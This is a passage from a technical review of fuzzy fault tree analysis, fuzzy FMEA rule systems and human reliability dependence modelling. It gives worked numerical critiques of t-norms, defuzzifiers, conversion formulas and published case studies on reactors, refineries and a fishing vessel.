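Some analysts find the fuzzy result too wide and change the arithmetic to narrow it. The extension principle gives a combination of inputs the smallest of their grades, but this is only one of a family of possible rules called t-norms. The weakest t-norm gives a combination the grade of one input if all the others are exactly at their peaks, and 0 otherwise.

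For A AND B, the analyst first holds B at 0.003 and varies A, which gives 3 to 12 in a million, then holds A at 0.002 and varies B, which gives 4 to 12 in a million. The result takes the wider spread on each side, giving the triangle (3, 6, 12) in a million, which is less than half as wide as the usual 2 to 24. It is a true triangle because only one input varies at a time. According to *Fuzzy arithmetic with product t-norm* (Soylu and Aslan, 2021), the t-norm used here is the only one under which multiplication preserves the shape.

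Kumar (2018), in *A Novel Weakest t-norm based Fuzzy Fault Tree Analysis*, applied weakest t-norm arithmetic to the system that shuts down a type of American nuclear reactor. Six experts judged the basic events in words, and the tree had 24 combinations of failures that could disable the system. Kumar's best estimate for the top event's possibility is (0.454, 0.482, 0.510), while Purba and colleagues had obtained (0.176, 0.471, 0.743) with ordinary fuzzy arithmetic. Kumar describes the narrower result as more exact.

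The arithmetic preserved the triangle exactly, but it shrank the uncertainty tenfold without any new information about the reactor. The entire spread of 0.028 on each side comes from one of the 24 combinations, the failure of two of the four trip relays. The experts' uncertainty about sensors, control rods and logic relays adds nothing. The weakest t-norm in effect assumes that the experts misjudged at most one event and were exactly right about the rest. If they were too optimistic about the equipment in general, many of their estimates would be too low at once, and the interval does not cover that case.

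Another problem with Kumar's calculation is that it carries possibility scores through the gates and converts only the final score to a probability. It also treats the 24 combinations as independent, although 20 of them contain either the event that a channel is out of service for testing or its complement. In the lower-bound run, the event and its complement both have a possibility of 0.27, which implies that the channel is equally unlikely to be out of service and in service. Dang's theorem would not help directly, since it covers only trees without complements.

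Other t-norms lie between the minimum and the weakest t-norm. Soylu and Aslan derive formulas for the product t-norm, which multiplies the grades, and use them to multiply (2, 3, 4) by (5, 7, 10). The peak is 21. A result of 30 gets a grade of 0.24 under the product t-norm, 0.49 under the usual minimum and 0 under the weakest t-norm. *Fuzzy arithmetic*, a chapter on construction engineering, argues for intermediate rules because alpha-cuts tend to overestimate uncertainty, while the weakest t-norm makes the result very sensitive to small changes in the inputs. The choice matters because each rule implies something different about how errors in the estimates are related.

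### Fuzzy propagation and Monte Carlo simulation

Engineers could carry uncertainty through a fault tree before fuzzy sets were introduced. Suresh, Babar and Venkat Raj (1996), in *Uncertainty in fault tree analysis*, call Monte Carlo simulation the conventional approach. The analyst gives each uncertain probability a distribution, draws one value for every basic event, calculates the probability of the top event, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty in the top event's probability.

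If the analyst treats the triangles for A and B as probability distributions and draws from them independently, 90% of the results for A AND B fall between about 4.4 and 14.4 in a million. This treatment is a further assumption, since a curve of membership grades is not a probability distribution. The fuzzy range, 2 to 24 in a million, is more than twice as wide, partly because the range at alpha = 0 includes the extremes, while a 90% interval cuts off the tails. The rest of the difference arises because the upper end of a fuzzy cut pairs a high value of A with a high value of B. In the simulation, A exceeds 0.003 in one draw out of six and B exceeds 0.0045 in slightly more, but both happen in only one draw out of 32.

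The difference between the methods' intervals grows with the size of the tree. Suppose an OR gate joins sixteen rare failures whose estimates are all equally uncertain. The ordinary fuzzy interval for the output is about sixteen times as wide as the interval for one input, because it allows all sixteen estimates to be too low together. Monte Carlo simulation draws the estimates independently, so their errors partly cancel and the interval is only about four times as wide. With the weakest t-norm, the interval is no wider than for a single input.

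How close each of these comes to the truth depends on where the estimates came from. If sixteen failure rates come from sixteen separate sets of records, independent errors are a reasonable assumption, and the fuzzy interval is far too cautious. But in fuzzy elicitation, the same few people usually judge every event with the same list of words. If the analyst has placed the fuzzy set for "low" too far to the left, every event the experts call "low" gets too low an estimate. Because these errors are all in the same direction, independent Monte Carlo draws understate the uncertainty in the result.

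A Monte Carlo analyst can allow for this by linking the draws for A and B. If A and B always rise and fall together, the 90% interval for the AND gate widens to about 3.4 to 18 in a million. The analyst has to decide how strong the link is, whereas alpha-cut arithmetic automatically assumes the worst case.

The failures may also be linked, for instance because one fire could destroy both pumps. Neither method accounts for this on its own, since both multiply probabilities at an AND gate. If the analyst knows nothing about how A and B are related, the probability that both happen could be anything from 0 to the smaller of their two probabilities. At the peaks, this range is 0 to 0.002, and its upper end is over 300 times the figure for independent failures. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) describes how earlier researchers relaxed the assumption of independence in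 a fault tree for a pressure tank and found that the original analysis had underestimated the probability of failure.

Analysts can combine methods within one tree. Baraldi and Zio (2008), in *A Combined Monte Carlo and Possibilistic Approach to Uncertainty Propagation*, describe some parameters of a nuclear plant model with probability distributions and others with fuzzy numbers, then compare this hybrid with purely probabilistic and purely fuzzy calculations. Flage, Baraldi and colleagues (2013), in *Probability and Possibility‐Based Representations of Uncertainty in Fault Tree Analysis*, do something similar on a simple fault tree, in part because experts may be reluctant to state precise probabilities. Combining methods seems sensible for a tank whose valve has decades of records and whose alarm has none.

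### A runaway reaction calculated several ways

Ferdous, Khan and colleagues (2011), in *Fault and Event Tree Analyses for Process Systems Risk Analysis*, ran one fault tree through Monte Carlo simulation, fuzzy sets and evidence theory. The top event is a runaway reaction in a chemical reactor. It happens if the cooling fails and the protective system does not work. The cooling fails if the pump fails, a line blocks or the water supply stops. The protective system fails if the dump valve fails or if two trips, one for low coolant flow and one for high temperature, both fail. These are the results when the basic events are independent:

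| Method | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Single probabilities | 0.00032 | none |
| Monte Carlo, 90% interval | 0.00013 | 0.00004 to 0.00023 |
| Fuzzy numbers, alpha = 0 | 0.0087 | 0 to 0.027 |
| Evidence theory, Dempster's rule | 0.00033 | 0.00003 to 0.00062 |
| Evidence theory, Yager's rule | 0.0020 | 0.00003 to 0.0039 |

The fuzzy range is about 140 times as wide as the Monte Carlo range, mostly because the two methods started from different inputs. The single-probability calculation uses a failure probability of 0.001 for the dump valve, while the expert's rating, "very low", is represented by the triangle (0, 0.025, 0.05). This is the lowest rating on the scale, and it peaks at 25 times the single probability. A Monte Carlo simulation with independent draws from the same fuzzy triangles would give roughly 0.003 to 0.015, about half the width of the fuzzy range. The arithmetic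 therefore accounts for a factor of about two, and the inputs for a factor of more than sixty. The Monte Carlo inputs also differed from the single probabilities. If they had the same averages and were drawn independently, the average result should match the single-probability result, but it is less than half that.

In the paper's other case, an event tree for a leak of liquefied petroleum gas, the ranges for the experts' words happened to fit the probabilities. One outcome depended on two events with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the ranges for the words were 0.85 to 0.955 and 0.045 to 0.15. The fuzzy range for that outcome was 2.6 to 9.7 in a million per year, and the 90% Monte Carlo interval was 2.0 to 10.2 in a million.

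Ferdous and colleagues also report that the fuzzy method reduced 10% uncertainty in the inputs to less than 1% in the results. For the runaway reaction, the figure of less than 1% is the change in the central value, which moved from 0.00871 to 0.00876. The interval around that value runs from 0.0074 to 0.0101, about 15% either side.

Evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed, lets an expert leave part of a judgement uncommitted. One expert assigned 0.15 to the pump failing and 0.75 to it working, and left 0.10 uncommitted. The lower bound for failure, called "belief", is 0.15. The upper bound, called "plausibility", adds the uncommitted 0.10 to give 0.25. The second expert's bounds were 0.25 and 0.35. *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (2013) argues that most such measures can be viewed as lower and upper probabilities, so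 an analyst can carry them through the gates as intervals.

The difficulty is in combining the experts' judgements. Dempster's rule multiplies their assignments, discards the part on which they contradict each other and scales up the rest. For the pump it gives 0.108 to 0.122, which is below both experts' estimates. The rule treats the two opinions like witness testimony on a yes-or-no question, so two experts who both lean towards "it will work" strengthen each other. This makes little sense when both are estimating how often a pump fails. Yager's rule counts the contradictory part as uncommitted and gives 0.078 to 0.373. That range contains both experts' estimates, and its higher upper end explains why the upper bound for the accident is six times higher under Yager's rule.

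Ferdous and colleagues then let the failures depend on one another, using a coefficient from 0 (independent) to 1 (perfectly dependent). The fuzzy range for the accident's probability was 0 to 0.027 with independent failures and 0 to 0.4 with perfectly dependent ones, which they present as a sign of how much dependence matters. Dependence does matter, but 0.4 is impossible. The accident requires the protective system to fail, and under the experts' triangular estimates the probability of that can't exceed 0.1, however the failures are related, or 0.05 if they are perfectly dependent. The error comes from the AND gate formula, which at full dependence returns the probability of whichever input the analyst lists second, here the cooling failure, instead of the smaller of the two probabilities.

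## How are fuzzy rules used to rate failure modes and human error?

In a fuzzy fault tree, experts judge the basic events, and the AND and OR gates determine how those judgements combine. Some risk questions have no such structure. For example, the laws of probability don't determine how much more attention a fault deserves because operators are unlikely to notice it, or how much one operator mistake raises the chance of the next. For these questions, analysts ask experts for ratings and for if-then rules, such as "if the failure is frequent and its consequences are severe, then the risk is high". A program then applies the rules to each case.

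The program usually does this by Mamdani inference, named after the engineer Ebrahim Mamdani. *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (1975, reprinted 1999) describes how Mamdani and Assilian turned a human operator's rules of thumb for running a model steam engine into an automatic controller, which worked far better than they had expected. Risk analysts later applied the technique to a harder job, since a bad rule about rare failures may go unnoticed for decades, whereas an engineer can correct a controller's bad rule when the engine races or stalls.

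### One alarm and three rules

Suppose an analyst wants to rate the risk from the storage tank's high-level alarm. On scales from 0 to 10, experts have rated how often it fails (occurrence) at 4 and how bad the result would be (severity) at 7. Risk is also rated from 0 to 10. On all three scales, "low" is the triangle (0, 0, 5), "medium" is (0, 5, 10) and "high" is (5, 10, 10).

The analyst first works out how closely these ratings match each rule. An occurrence of 4 has a grade of 0.2 for "low" and 0.8 for "medium". A severity of 7 has a grade of 0.6 for "medium" and 0.4 for "high". If a rule joins two conditions with "and", its degree of match is the smaller of the two grades.

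| Rule | Occurrence | Severity | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If occurrence is low and severity is medium, risk is low | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2. If occurrence is medium and severity is medium, risk is medium | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3. If occurrence is medium and severity is high, risk is high | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The analyst then clips each rule's risk triangle at the height of the rule's match, keeping the part of "low" below 0.2, the part of "medium" below 0.6 and the part of "high" below 0.4. The union of the three clipped shapes is the highest of them at each risk value. It starts at a height of 0.2, rises to 0.6 at a risk of 3, stays there until 7, falls to 0.4 at 8 and stays flat to 10.

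The last step is to calculate the centroid. The area under the curve is 4.7, and the integral of risk times grade is 24.77, so the alarm's risk score is 24.77/4.7 = 5.27.

No rule covers low occurrence combined with high severity, although the alarm matches that combination to a grade of 0.2. The score would be 5.27 whether the experts rated this combination "low", "medium" or "high", because the union already contains each of those triangles up to at least 0.2.

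An expert's rule can therefore have no effect, even when it fits the case perfectly. *Mamdani Fuzzy Systems for Modelling and Simulation* (Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2018) gives an example with two rules. If X is approximately less than three, Y is greater than five, and if X is approximately less than two, Y is about nine. An input of 1 fully satisfies both conditions, so a reader would conclude that Y is 9, but the Mamdani output is 7.47. The curve for "about nine" lies inside the curve for "greater than five", so the union of the two is the same as the "greater than five" curve alone.

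Izquierdo and Izquierdo also show that a single rule can produce an output that contradicts it. Under "if X is large, then Y is not about five", the curve for "not about five" is high at both ends and zero in the middle, and its centroid is exactly 5. They accept that Mamdani systems are good at approximating a known relationship between inputs and outputs, which is what a controller needs, but they object to using one to find out what a set of rules implies. Risk analysis is much closer to the second use, since analysts rarely have known outputs to fit.

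### Why engineers wanted to replace the risk priority number

Safety analysts apply fuzzy rules most often in failure mode and effects analysis. In the ordinary version, a team rates each failure mode (a way a part can fail) from 1 to 10 for occurrence, severity and detection. A high detection rating means the failure is hard to notice in time. The team multiplies the three ratings to get the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000, and addresses the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

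Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019), in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*, collect criticisms of the risk priority number. About 88% of the values between 1 and 1,000 can never occur, and the highest possible value below 1,000 is 900. Other values result from many different combinations of ratings. For example, 24 combinations give 60, including severity 10 with occurrence 2 and detection 3, and severity 2 with occurrence 5 and detection 6. The first might be a rare explosion and the second a frequent nuisance, but they get the same priority. The three factors also count equally, whether or not the team thinks they should.

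The more basic fault is multiplying the ratings at all, because multiplication makes sense only on a scale with a true zero. Quality Digest illustrates this with temperatures. Dividing 60 degrees by 80 gives 0.75, but the ratio means nothing because the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales both put zero at an arbitrary point. Ratings are even less suited to multiplication, since nobody has established that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 7 to 8.

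How a team numbers its rating scales can change which failure it fixes first. Suppose failure A has an occurrence of 2 and a severity of 9, failure B has 4 and 5, and both are equally hard to detect. The product of occurrence and severity is 18 for A and 20 for B. If the team had numbered its occurrence scale from 2 to 11 instead of from 1 to 10, the products would be 27 for A and 25 for B, so the order would reverse even though the failures are the same.

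Some fixes for the risk priority number need no fuzzy sets. If each step on a scale multiplies the underlying frequency or damage by the same factor, the ratings behave like logarithms and should be added. According to Ciani and colleagues, the 2018 edition of the international standard IEC 60812 includes such a sum as an alternative. The sum can take every whole number in its range, but as many as 75 combinations of ratings share one total. In *Investigating the Effect of Hospital Infection Control Informatization*, a hospital team used another fix, from the car industry's guidelines. The team still calculated the risk priority number, but it also looked up each combination of the three ratings in a table that assigns a high, medium or low action priority.

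That table is already a set of if-then rules with sharp boundaries. Bowles and Peláez had proposed the fuzzy version much earlier, in *Fuzzy logic prioritization of failures* (1995). They represent severity, frequency and detectability as fuzzy sets, match them against a rule base and defuzzify the result into a score for the failure's riskiness.

### Fuzzy failure mode analysis on a fishing boat

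Pillay and Wang, in *Risk Assessment of Fishing Vessels Using Fuzzy Set Approach*, applied the idea to a hydraulic winch. Their records covered repairs that contractors made in dock but not the crew's temporary fixes at sea. They used a fuzzy fault tree to estimate how likely each failure was and left the result in words, from "remote" to "very high".

For severity, they rated each failure from 1 to 4 for its effect on the crew, the environment, the equipment and the catch. Two failures with the same total could fall into different classes. Ratings of 3, 3, 1 and 1 have the same total as 2, 2, 2 and 2, but the first failure could cause a major injury, so its highest rating puts it in a worse class. It belongs to "critical" and "catastrophic" with a grade of 0.5 each, while the second belongs to "critical" with a grade of 1 and to "catastrophic" with a grade of 0.2. The best argument for rules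 is that they can express this kind of judgement, which a product of ratings can't.

A table of twenty rules then combines five words for likelihood with four for severity. In their worked example, an event's likelihood is "moderate" to a grade of 1, "high" to 0.6 and "low" to 0.5, and its severity is fully "marginal". The first two likelihoods lead to "important" and the third to "moderate" risk. Pillay and Wang take the peaks of those two risk words, 6 and 4, and weight them by their grades:

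(1 × 6 + 0.5 × 4)/1.5 = 5.33.

Engineers use the 5.33 rating to prioritize the event for repair or review. It is not a probability, so they can't use it as a risk parameter in a fault tree.

### How many rules, and in what order?

Two ratings with a few words each need only a small table, but a complete rule base for three ratings with five words each has 125 rules. *Fuzzy FMECA analysis of radioactive gas recovery system* (Buffa, Giardina and colleagues, 2020) uses five words for occurrence, six for detection and ten for severity, which makes 300 combinations. Ciani and colleagues consider it unrealistic to ask an expert for hundreds of judgements. They also see a contradiction in using fuzzy sets to make the ratings less subjective and then relying on experts' subjective opinions for the rules.

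Buffa and colleagues, who studied a facility in Italy that stores radioactive exhaust gas until it decays, instead asked five experts how much each word and each factor should count, and used these weights to build the rules. This is far less work, but rules built from weights are likely to behave much like a weighted score, and the reason for using rules was that experts could express things with them that they couldn't express with a score.

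The scale for the final priority has ten words, whose combined weights are 0.316, 0.322, 0.479, 0.485, 0.648, 0.658, 0.821, 0.837, 0.995 and 1.000. These weights fall into five close pairs, so the experts could distinguish only about five levels of priority.

Another shortcut is to leave rules out. In *Monotone Fuzzy Systems*, Tay describes a procedure that guides users to the most important rules. Tay tested it on three semiconductor manufacturing cases and found that the scores still agreed with the experts' knowledge. The alarm example makes this plausible, since one missing rule there had no effect, whatever answer the experts would have given.

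If one failure mode is at least as bad as another on every rating, its score should not be lower. A priority list without this property, called monotonicity, is hard to defend. Tay (2009), in *On Fuzzy inference system based Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA) methodology*, noted that people had applied fuzzy risk priority numbers to nuclear plants, an engine and a semiconductor line while paying little attention to whether the scores were valid. Jee, Tay and Lim (2015), in *A new two-stage fuzzy inference system-based approach to prioritize failures*, conclude that monotonicity needs a rule base that is both complete and in the right order, and that gathering all the rules from users is impractical. Experts who write rules one at a time also contradict themselves. Kerk, Tay and Lim (2019) assume that real rule bases may be inconsistent, incomplete or out of order, and use intervals to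 represent the resulting uncertainty.

Even with a perfectly ordered rule base, a failure's risk score can fall as the failure becomes more frequent. For example, the experts might add a fourth rule for the tank alarm: if occurrence is high and severity is high, risk is high. A failure with a severity of 10 and an occurrence of 5 matches rule 3 completely and scores 8.33. If its occurrence rises to 7, it matches rule 3 to a grade of 0.6 and the new rule to 0.4, so the analyst clips "high" at 0.6, the larger of the two grades. Clipping removes the tip of the triangle, which lies to the right of the centroid, so the centroid moves left and the score drops to 8.14.

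The drop is small but enough to swap two neighbours on a priority list. If "high" were the symmetrical triangle (5, 10, 15), its centroid would stay at 10 wherever the analyst clipped it. Van Broekhoven and De Baets (2009), in *Only Smooth Rule Bases Can Generate Monotone Mamdani–Assilian Models*, worked out general conditions that prevent such drops. A model with one input avoids them if the sloping sides of all its output shapes are equally long. For two or more inputs, they advise multiplying the grades in a rule instead of taking the smallest, and using rules in which neighbouring conditions lead to the same word or the next one.

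Fuzzy rules are applied only after a team has rated the failure modes. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, a hospital study of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, compared a team's ordinary ratings with the hospital's incident reports and found no significant correlation. The team rated both probability and severity much higher than the reports suggested. Staff don't report every incident, so the team may have been partly right. But it also left out missed doses, the type of failure that staff reported most often, and fuzzy rules can't rank a failure mode that nobody has listed.

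### When one error makes another more likely

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to make mistakes in tasks such as responding to an alarm. Much of its input is verbal, so it suits fuzzy methods. *Fuzzy Human Reliability Analysis* (Baziuk, Rivera and Núñez Mc Leod, 2016) reviews the field and describes systems such as HEROS, in which the analyst describes working conditions in words and receives a verbal rating of how likely an error is. The review also cites serious doubts within the discipline about its assumptions on human behaviour. Fuzzy rules inherit those assumptions.

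One parameter in this field depends almost entirely on judgement: the chance that an operator who has already failed at one task will fail at the next. Suppose each error has a probability of 0.001 on its own. If the errors are independent, both happen with a probability of one in a million. But someone who has misunderstood the situation may well get both tasks wrong. A handbook from 1983 for the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP, gives five levels of dependence and a formula for each, in which N is the error probability without dependence:

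| Dependence | Chance of the second error | If N = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.051 |
| Medium | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.14 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

Even low dependence makes the double error about fifty times as likely. The formulas are simple, but choosing the level of dependence is difficult. In *Comparing the Treatment of Uncertainty in Bayesian Networks and Fuzzy Expert Systems*, Baraldi, Podofillini and colleagues built two programs to choose it, one with fuzzy rules and one with a Bayesian network.

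Both programs use the same four inputs: how close together the two tasks are in time, how similar their cues are, how similar their goals are, and whether the same people perform them. Experts supplied 24 rules for extreme situations, for example that tasks with completely similar cues but unrelated goals are highly related. An interpolation procedure filled in the rest. For each input, the analyst marks a point or a range on a scale with concrete anchors, such as "same team" for the performers, and never sees a membership function.

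The network was meant to use the same 24 rules, with its own standard procedure for filling in the rules that no expert had given. In the first test it rated dependence one level higher than the fuzzy system did, only because the two procedures filled in the missing rules differently. With an error probability of 0.001, moving from low to medium dependence nearly triples the chance of the second error. Baraldi and colleagues set this difference aside to concentrate on uncertainty, and rebuilt the network to copy the fuzzy rules exactly, including the interpolated ones.

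### Fuzzy rules against a Bayesian network

The first case concerns a boiling water reactor that has failed to shut down automatically. The operators inject boron, which absorbs neutrons, and must block a system that would otherwise depressurise the reactor. If they forget to block it, low-pressure pumps start and may dilute the boron. The operators then have about 15 minutes to limit the flow, and the task is to estimate how likely they are to fail at this too.

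When each input was marked as a single point, the rebuilt network and the fuzzy system nearly agreed. The fuzzy system graded low dependence 0.8, medium 0.2 and zero 0.15, and the network also favoured low. Replacing "15 minutes" with a range of 5 to 20 minutes changed the results little, although the fuzzy system gave somewhat more weight to zero and medium.

The programs gave different results when several inputs were vague. In an artificial case, the tasks were eight hours apart, and the analyst could only rate cues, goals and performers between 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fuzzy system gave low, medium and high dependence a full grade of 1 each, while the network assigned most of the probability to low and medium.

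The difference starts with how each program treats a range. The range from 0.7 to 0.9 contains one point where similarity of cues is fully "high" and another where it is fully "complete". In the fuzzy system, one such point is enough for a full match, so both words get a grade of 1. The network spreads probability evenly over the range and averages the membership grades, which gives about 0.73 for "high" and 0.25 for "complete".

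Under the rules, high dependence requires both cues and performers to be "complete". Performers had the same range, so if they have the same probabilities, the network multiplies 0.25 by 0.25 and gets about a 6% probability of high dependence. The multiplication assumes that the analyst's errors about the two inputs are unrelated, just as independent Monte Carlo draws do in a fault tree. The fuzzy system allows all inputs to take their worst values at once. Baraldi and colleagues note that a cautious analyst would therefore choose high dependence with the fuzzy system and medium with the network. An error probability of 0.001 would become 0.50 under high dependence and 0.14 under medium.

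Baraldi and colleagues criticise the network's even spread of probability because an analyst who knows only that a value lies between 0.7 and 0.9 has no grounds for saying that the lower half of the range is exactly as likely as the upper half. They mention that sets of probability distributions could avoid this within probability theory, so fuzzy sets are not the only remedy.

The fuzzy system's output, by contrast, is hard to use. In another assessment, its most representative value for the probability of the second error was 0.05, close to the network's median of 0.04. Its alpha-cut at 0.1 ran from 0.0004 to 0.93, while the network's 90% interval ran from 0.0006 to 0.2. A plant's probabilistic safety assessment can use the network's interval directly, but it can't use the alpha-cut that way because the ends of an alpha-cut are not percentiles.

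They recommend the Bayesian network whenever the analyst can put probability distributions on the inputs. Where knowledge is very limited, they found that the fuzzy system seemed to represent the uncertainty more transparently. They do not name a better method overall, because no data exist on how often operators in such situations fail a second time. Experts can examine the assumptions and judge whether the outputs look reasonable, but these experts are largely the same kind of people who supplied the 24 rules.

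## How much of the answer comes from the analyst's choices?

Without failure records, nobody can check a converted probability directly, but an analyst can keep the experts' words the same, vary the conversion, and see how much the result changes. For the storage tank's high-level alarm, two experts said "low" and two said "fairly low", and the standard steps turned this into a failure probability of 0.00073. Each row below changes only one thing.

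| What changes | Alarm's failure probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00073 |
| All four experts say "low" | 0.00022 |
| All four experts say "fairly low" | 0.0023 |
| The four experts get equal weights | 0.00089 |
| The two words come from Kabir and Papadopoulos's seven-word scale | 0.00057 |
| Onisawa's formula has a square root instead of a cube root | 0.00022 |
| Onisawa's formula has its anchor at 0.001 instead of 0.005 | 0.000082 |
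| Distance to the centroid replaces the centroid | 0.0031 |
| The area defuzzification technique replaces the centroid | 0.0000019 |

If all the experts shift from one word to the next, the result changes about tenfold. Moving the anchor has about as large an effect, and 0.001 is a defensible anchor because it is the lower end of the range for errors in routine tasks. The weights and the choice of scale matter less.

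The defuzzifier matters far more. From the same "low" and "fairly low" votes on the alarm, the centroid gives a probability of 0.00073 and the area technique gives 0.0000019, which is 385 times lower. No set of answers could bring the centroid's result down to 0.0000019, because even four votes for "very low" give 0.0000028. With the area technique, all four experts would have to say "very high" for the probability to reach 0.00073.

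### What the area technique measures

Purba, Lu and colleagues (2012) proposed the technique in *An area defuzzification technique to assess nuclear event reliability data*, for nuclear plant events with too little history for a statistical estimate. Purba (2013) derives it in full in *Framework, Approach and System of Intelligent Fault Tree Analysis*. It works as follows for the alarm's merged triangle, (0.083, 0.283, 0.483).

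1. The analyst draws a horizontal line at the height of the centroid, which is 1/3 for every triangle. The line crosses the left side at 0.15 and the right side at 0.417.
2. The analyst takes the rectangle under the line from 0 to the left crossing. Its area is 0.15 × 1/3 = 0.05.
3. The analyst adds the small corner of the triangle to the right of the second crossing, which has an area of 0.011.

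The total is 0.061. For any triangle (a, b, c) it simplifies to (4a + b + c)/18.

The centroid is a position on the possibility scale, but this score is an area, which for a triangle can never exceed 1/3. The analyst still puts it into Onisawa's formula, which is meant for possibilities between 0 and 1, so no triangular rating can produce a probability above 0.0013. That limit is below the formula's reference point of 0.005 for errors in routine work. An analyst who uses the area technique to estimate how often an operator misses an alarm has therefore ruled out most of the usual answers before speaking to any expert.

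Purba required a suitable defuzzifier to give values between one in a trillion and 0.01, because failure probabilities recorded at nuclear plants are mostly below 0.01. The area technique meets this requirement, and it came closest to reactor records in Purba's comparison of five defuzzifiers. That is a reason to use it on reactor components, but it gives little reason to use it on a refinery blower.

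A worse problem is that vaguer words make the alarm look safer, which is the wrong way round for a safety analysis. If a symmetrical triangle peaks at m and extends w to either side, its score is m/3 − w/6, so a wider triangle gets a lower score. If the experts' words had stood for exact values and the merged result had been the single point 0.283, the alarm's failure probability would have been 0.000013. With the usual width it is 0.0000019, about seven times lower.

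Purba's thesis compares three triangles for the word "moderate", all peaking at 0.5. From narrowest to widest, they give failure rates of 0.000097, 0.000079 and 0.000064. Purba chose the widest because it gave the lowest failure rate and nuclear failure rates are mostly very small. So the width of "moderate" reflects the answer Purba was looking for, not how vague the word is to an engineer.

The distance technique in the table is not Purba's own, but Purba and colleagues use it in their paper on combining recorded probabilities with fuzzy numbers. They measure the straight-line distance from the graph's origin to the triangle's centre of gravity, which counts the height of the centre as well as its horizontal position. Since the height is always 1/3, the score can never fall below 1/3, and the probability can never fall below 0.0013. For a triangular rating, that is also the highest probability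 the area technique can give, so the two methods can't agree on any basic event.

### The reach of the scale

An expert can only choose from the words on the list, so the lowest and highest words set the limits of what the panel can express. These are the probabilities on the refinery scale when all the experts choose the same word:

| Word | Centroid | Area technique | Distance technique |
|---|---|---|---|
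| Very low | 1 in 350,000 | 1 in 19 billion | 1 in 740 |
| Low | 1 in 4,500 | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 470 |
| Fairly low | 1 in 430 | 1 in 61,000 | 1 in 170 |
| Fairly high | 1 in 100 | 1 in 8,600 | 1 in 59 |
| High | 1 in 28 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 17 |
| Very high | 1 in 9 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 3 |

The centroid technique cannot give an event a probability below about 3 in a million. A component that really fails once in ten million demands therefore gets a probability at least 28 times too high, even if every expert knows how reliable it is. The area technique can represent such a component, but its lowest value is hard to take seriously as a judgement, because nobody's experience of a check valve can support a rate of one failure in 19 billion years, which is longer than the age of the universe.

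The choice of technique also changes the spacing between the terms. The probability rises 78-fold from "very low" to "low" with the centroid and 1,600-fold with the area technique, but it less than doubles with the distance technique. An expert hesitating between those two terms cannot know how much difference choosing one over the other will make.

Results at the low end also depend heavily on how the analyst draws the triangles. If "very low" is (0, 0, 0.1) instead of (0, 0, 0.2), the probability calculated from its centroid falls by a factor of 33, from 2.8 in a million to 0.085 in a million. The same change to "very high", from (0.8, 1, 1) to (0.9, 1, 1), raises its probability only from 0.11 to 0.18. The drawing therefore matters most for the rarest failures, which are also the least likely to have records. Analysts seldom have much basis for choosing the shapes. *Quantitative risk estimation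 of CNG station by using fuzzy bayesian networks*, for instance, followed an earlier study in using trapezoids.

*On Converting Crisp Failure Possibility into Probability for Reliability of Complex Systems* (Sahin, Yazidi and colleagues, 2021) points out drawbacks in one of the formulas that analysts use to turn a possibility score into a probability, and discusses ways to improve it. The paper suggests that researchers rethink earlier studies in light of its proposal. The figures above support this, at least for Onisawa's formula. But a better formula would still need constants, and setting them would require knowing how often the events that experts call "low" actually happen. Where nobody knows this, the new formula would also rest on convention.

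Analysts can avoid the formula by drawing the triangles on the probability scale, the kind of input that Dang and colleagues assume. This removes the defuzzifier and the cube root from the inputs. It also makes the analyst's assumption visible, because anyone can see from the triangle what "low" is supposed to mean and object to it.

### Averaging scores is not averaging probabilities

The standard procedure averages the experts' triangles and then converts the result to a probability. The order matters because the conversion formula is strongly nonlinear. Suppose two equally weighted experts answer "very low" and "very high". Their averaged triangle has a centroid of 0.5, which converts to a probability of 0.005. If the analyst converts each answer first, the two probabilities are 0.0000028 and 0.11. Their arithmetic mean is 0.056, and their geometric mean, which averages the exponents,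 is 0.00056. The standard result is about one-eleventh of the arithmetic mean and nine times the geometric mean.

Each of the other averages has a clear meaning. If the analyst thinks either expert is equally likely to be right, the chance of a failure is the arithmetic mean, 0.056, because there is a one-in-two chance that the failure probability is 0.11. The geometric mean is a compromise for experts who think in powers of ten. An analyst could defend either one, but 0.005 is harder to defend. The two answers happen to average to a score of one half, and at that score Onisawa's formula returns its anchor, the error rate for routine tasks, whatever the experts were judging.

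When a panel nearly agrees, it makes little difference whether the experts' scores are averaged before or after they are converted to probabilities. The alarm's probability is 0.00073 with averaged scores, 0.0011 with the arithmetic mean of the probabilities and 0.00059 with their geometric mean. The gap grows with disagreement. For the seven refinery valves that the technician rated "high", the engineer "low" and the senior pair "fairly low", averaging the scores gives 0.0033 with the centroid, while the arithmetic mean of the four probabilities is 0.0088. Most of that 0.0088 comes from the technician's rating, which has less influence when the scores are averaged first.

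### Five words or six

The refinery team also tested one of these choices, the rating scale. Bekbaki, Nebhani and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Using the Fuzzy Fault Tree Analysis* (two of the names are spelled differently in the later paper), had the four experts rate the 32 basic events on both the six-word scale and a five-word scale with "medium" in the middle and peaks 0.25 apart. The team applied the area technique and Onisawa's formula to both sets of ratings. The probability of a shutdown was 0.000364 per year with five words and 0.000476 with six, about 30% higher. Bekbaki and colleagues conclude that the fuzzy approach is consistent.

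The two totals agree mainly because a single event, the failure of an air blower, accounts for 89% of the total on the five-word scale and 94% on the six-word scale. Comparing the totals therefore shows something about how the two scales treat "high" and "very high", but very little about the other 31 events. The five-word scale gave a higher probability for 26 of the 32 events, although its total was lower.

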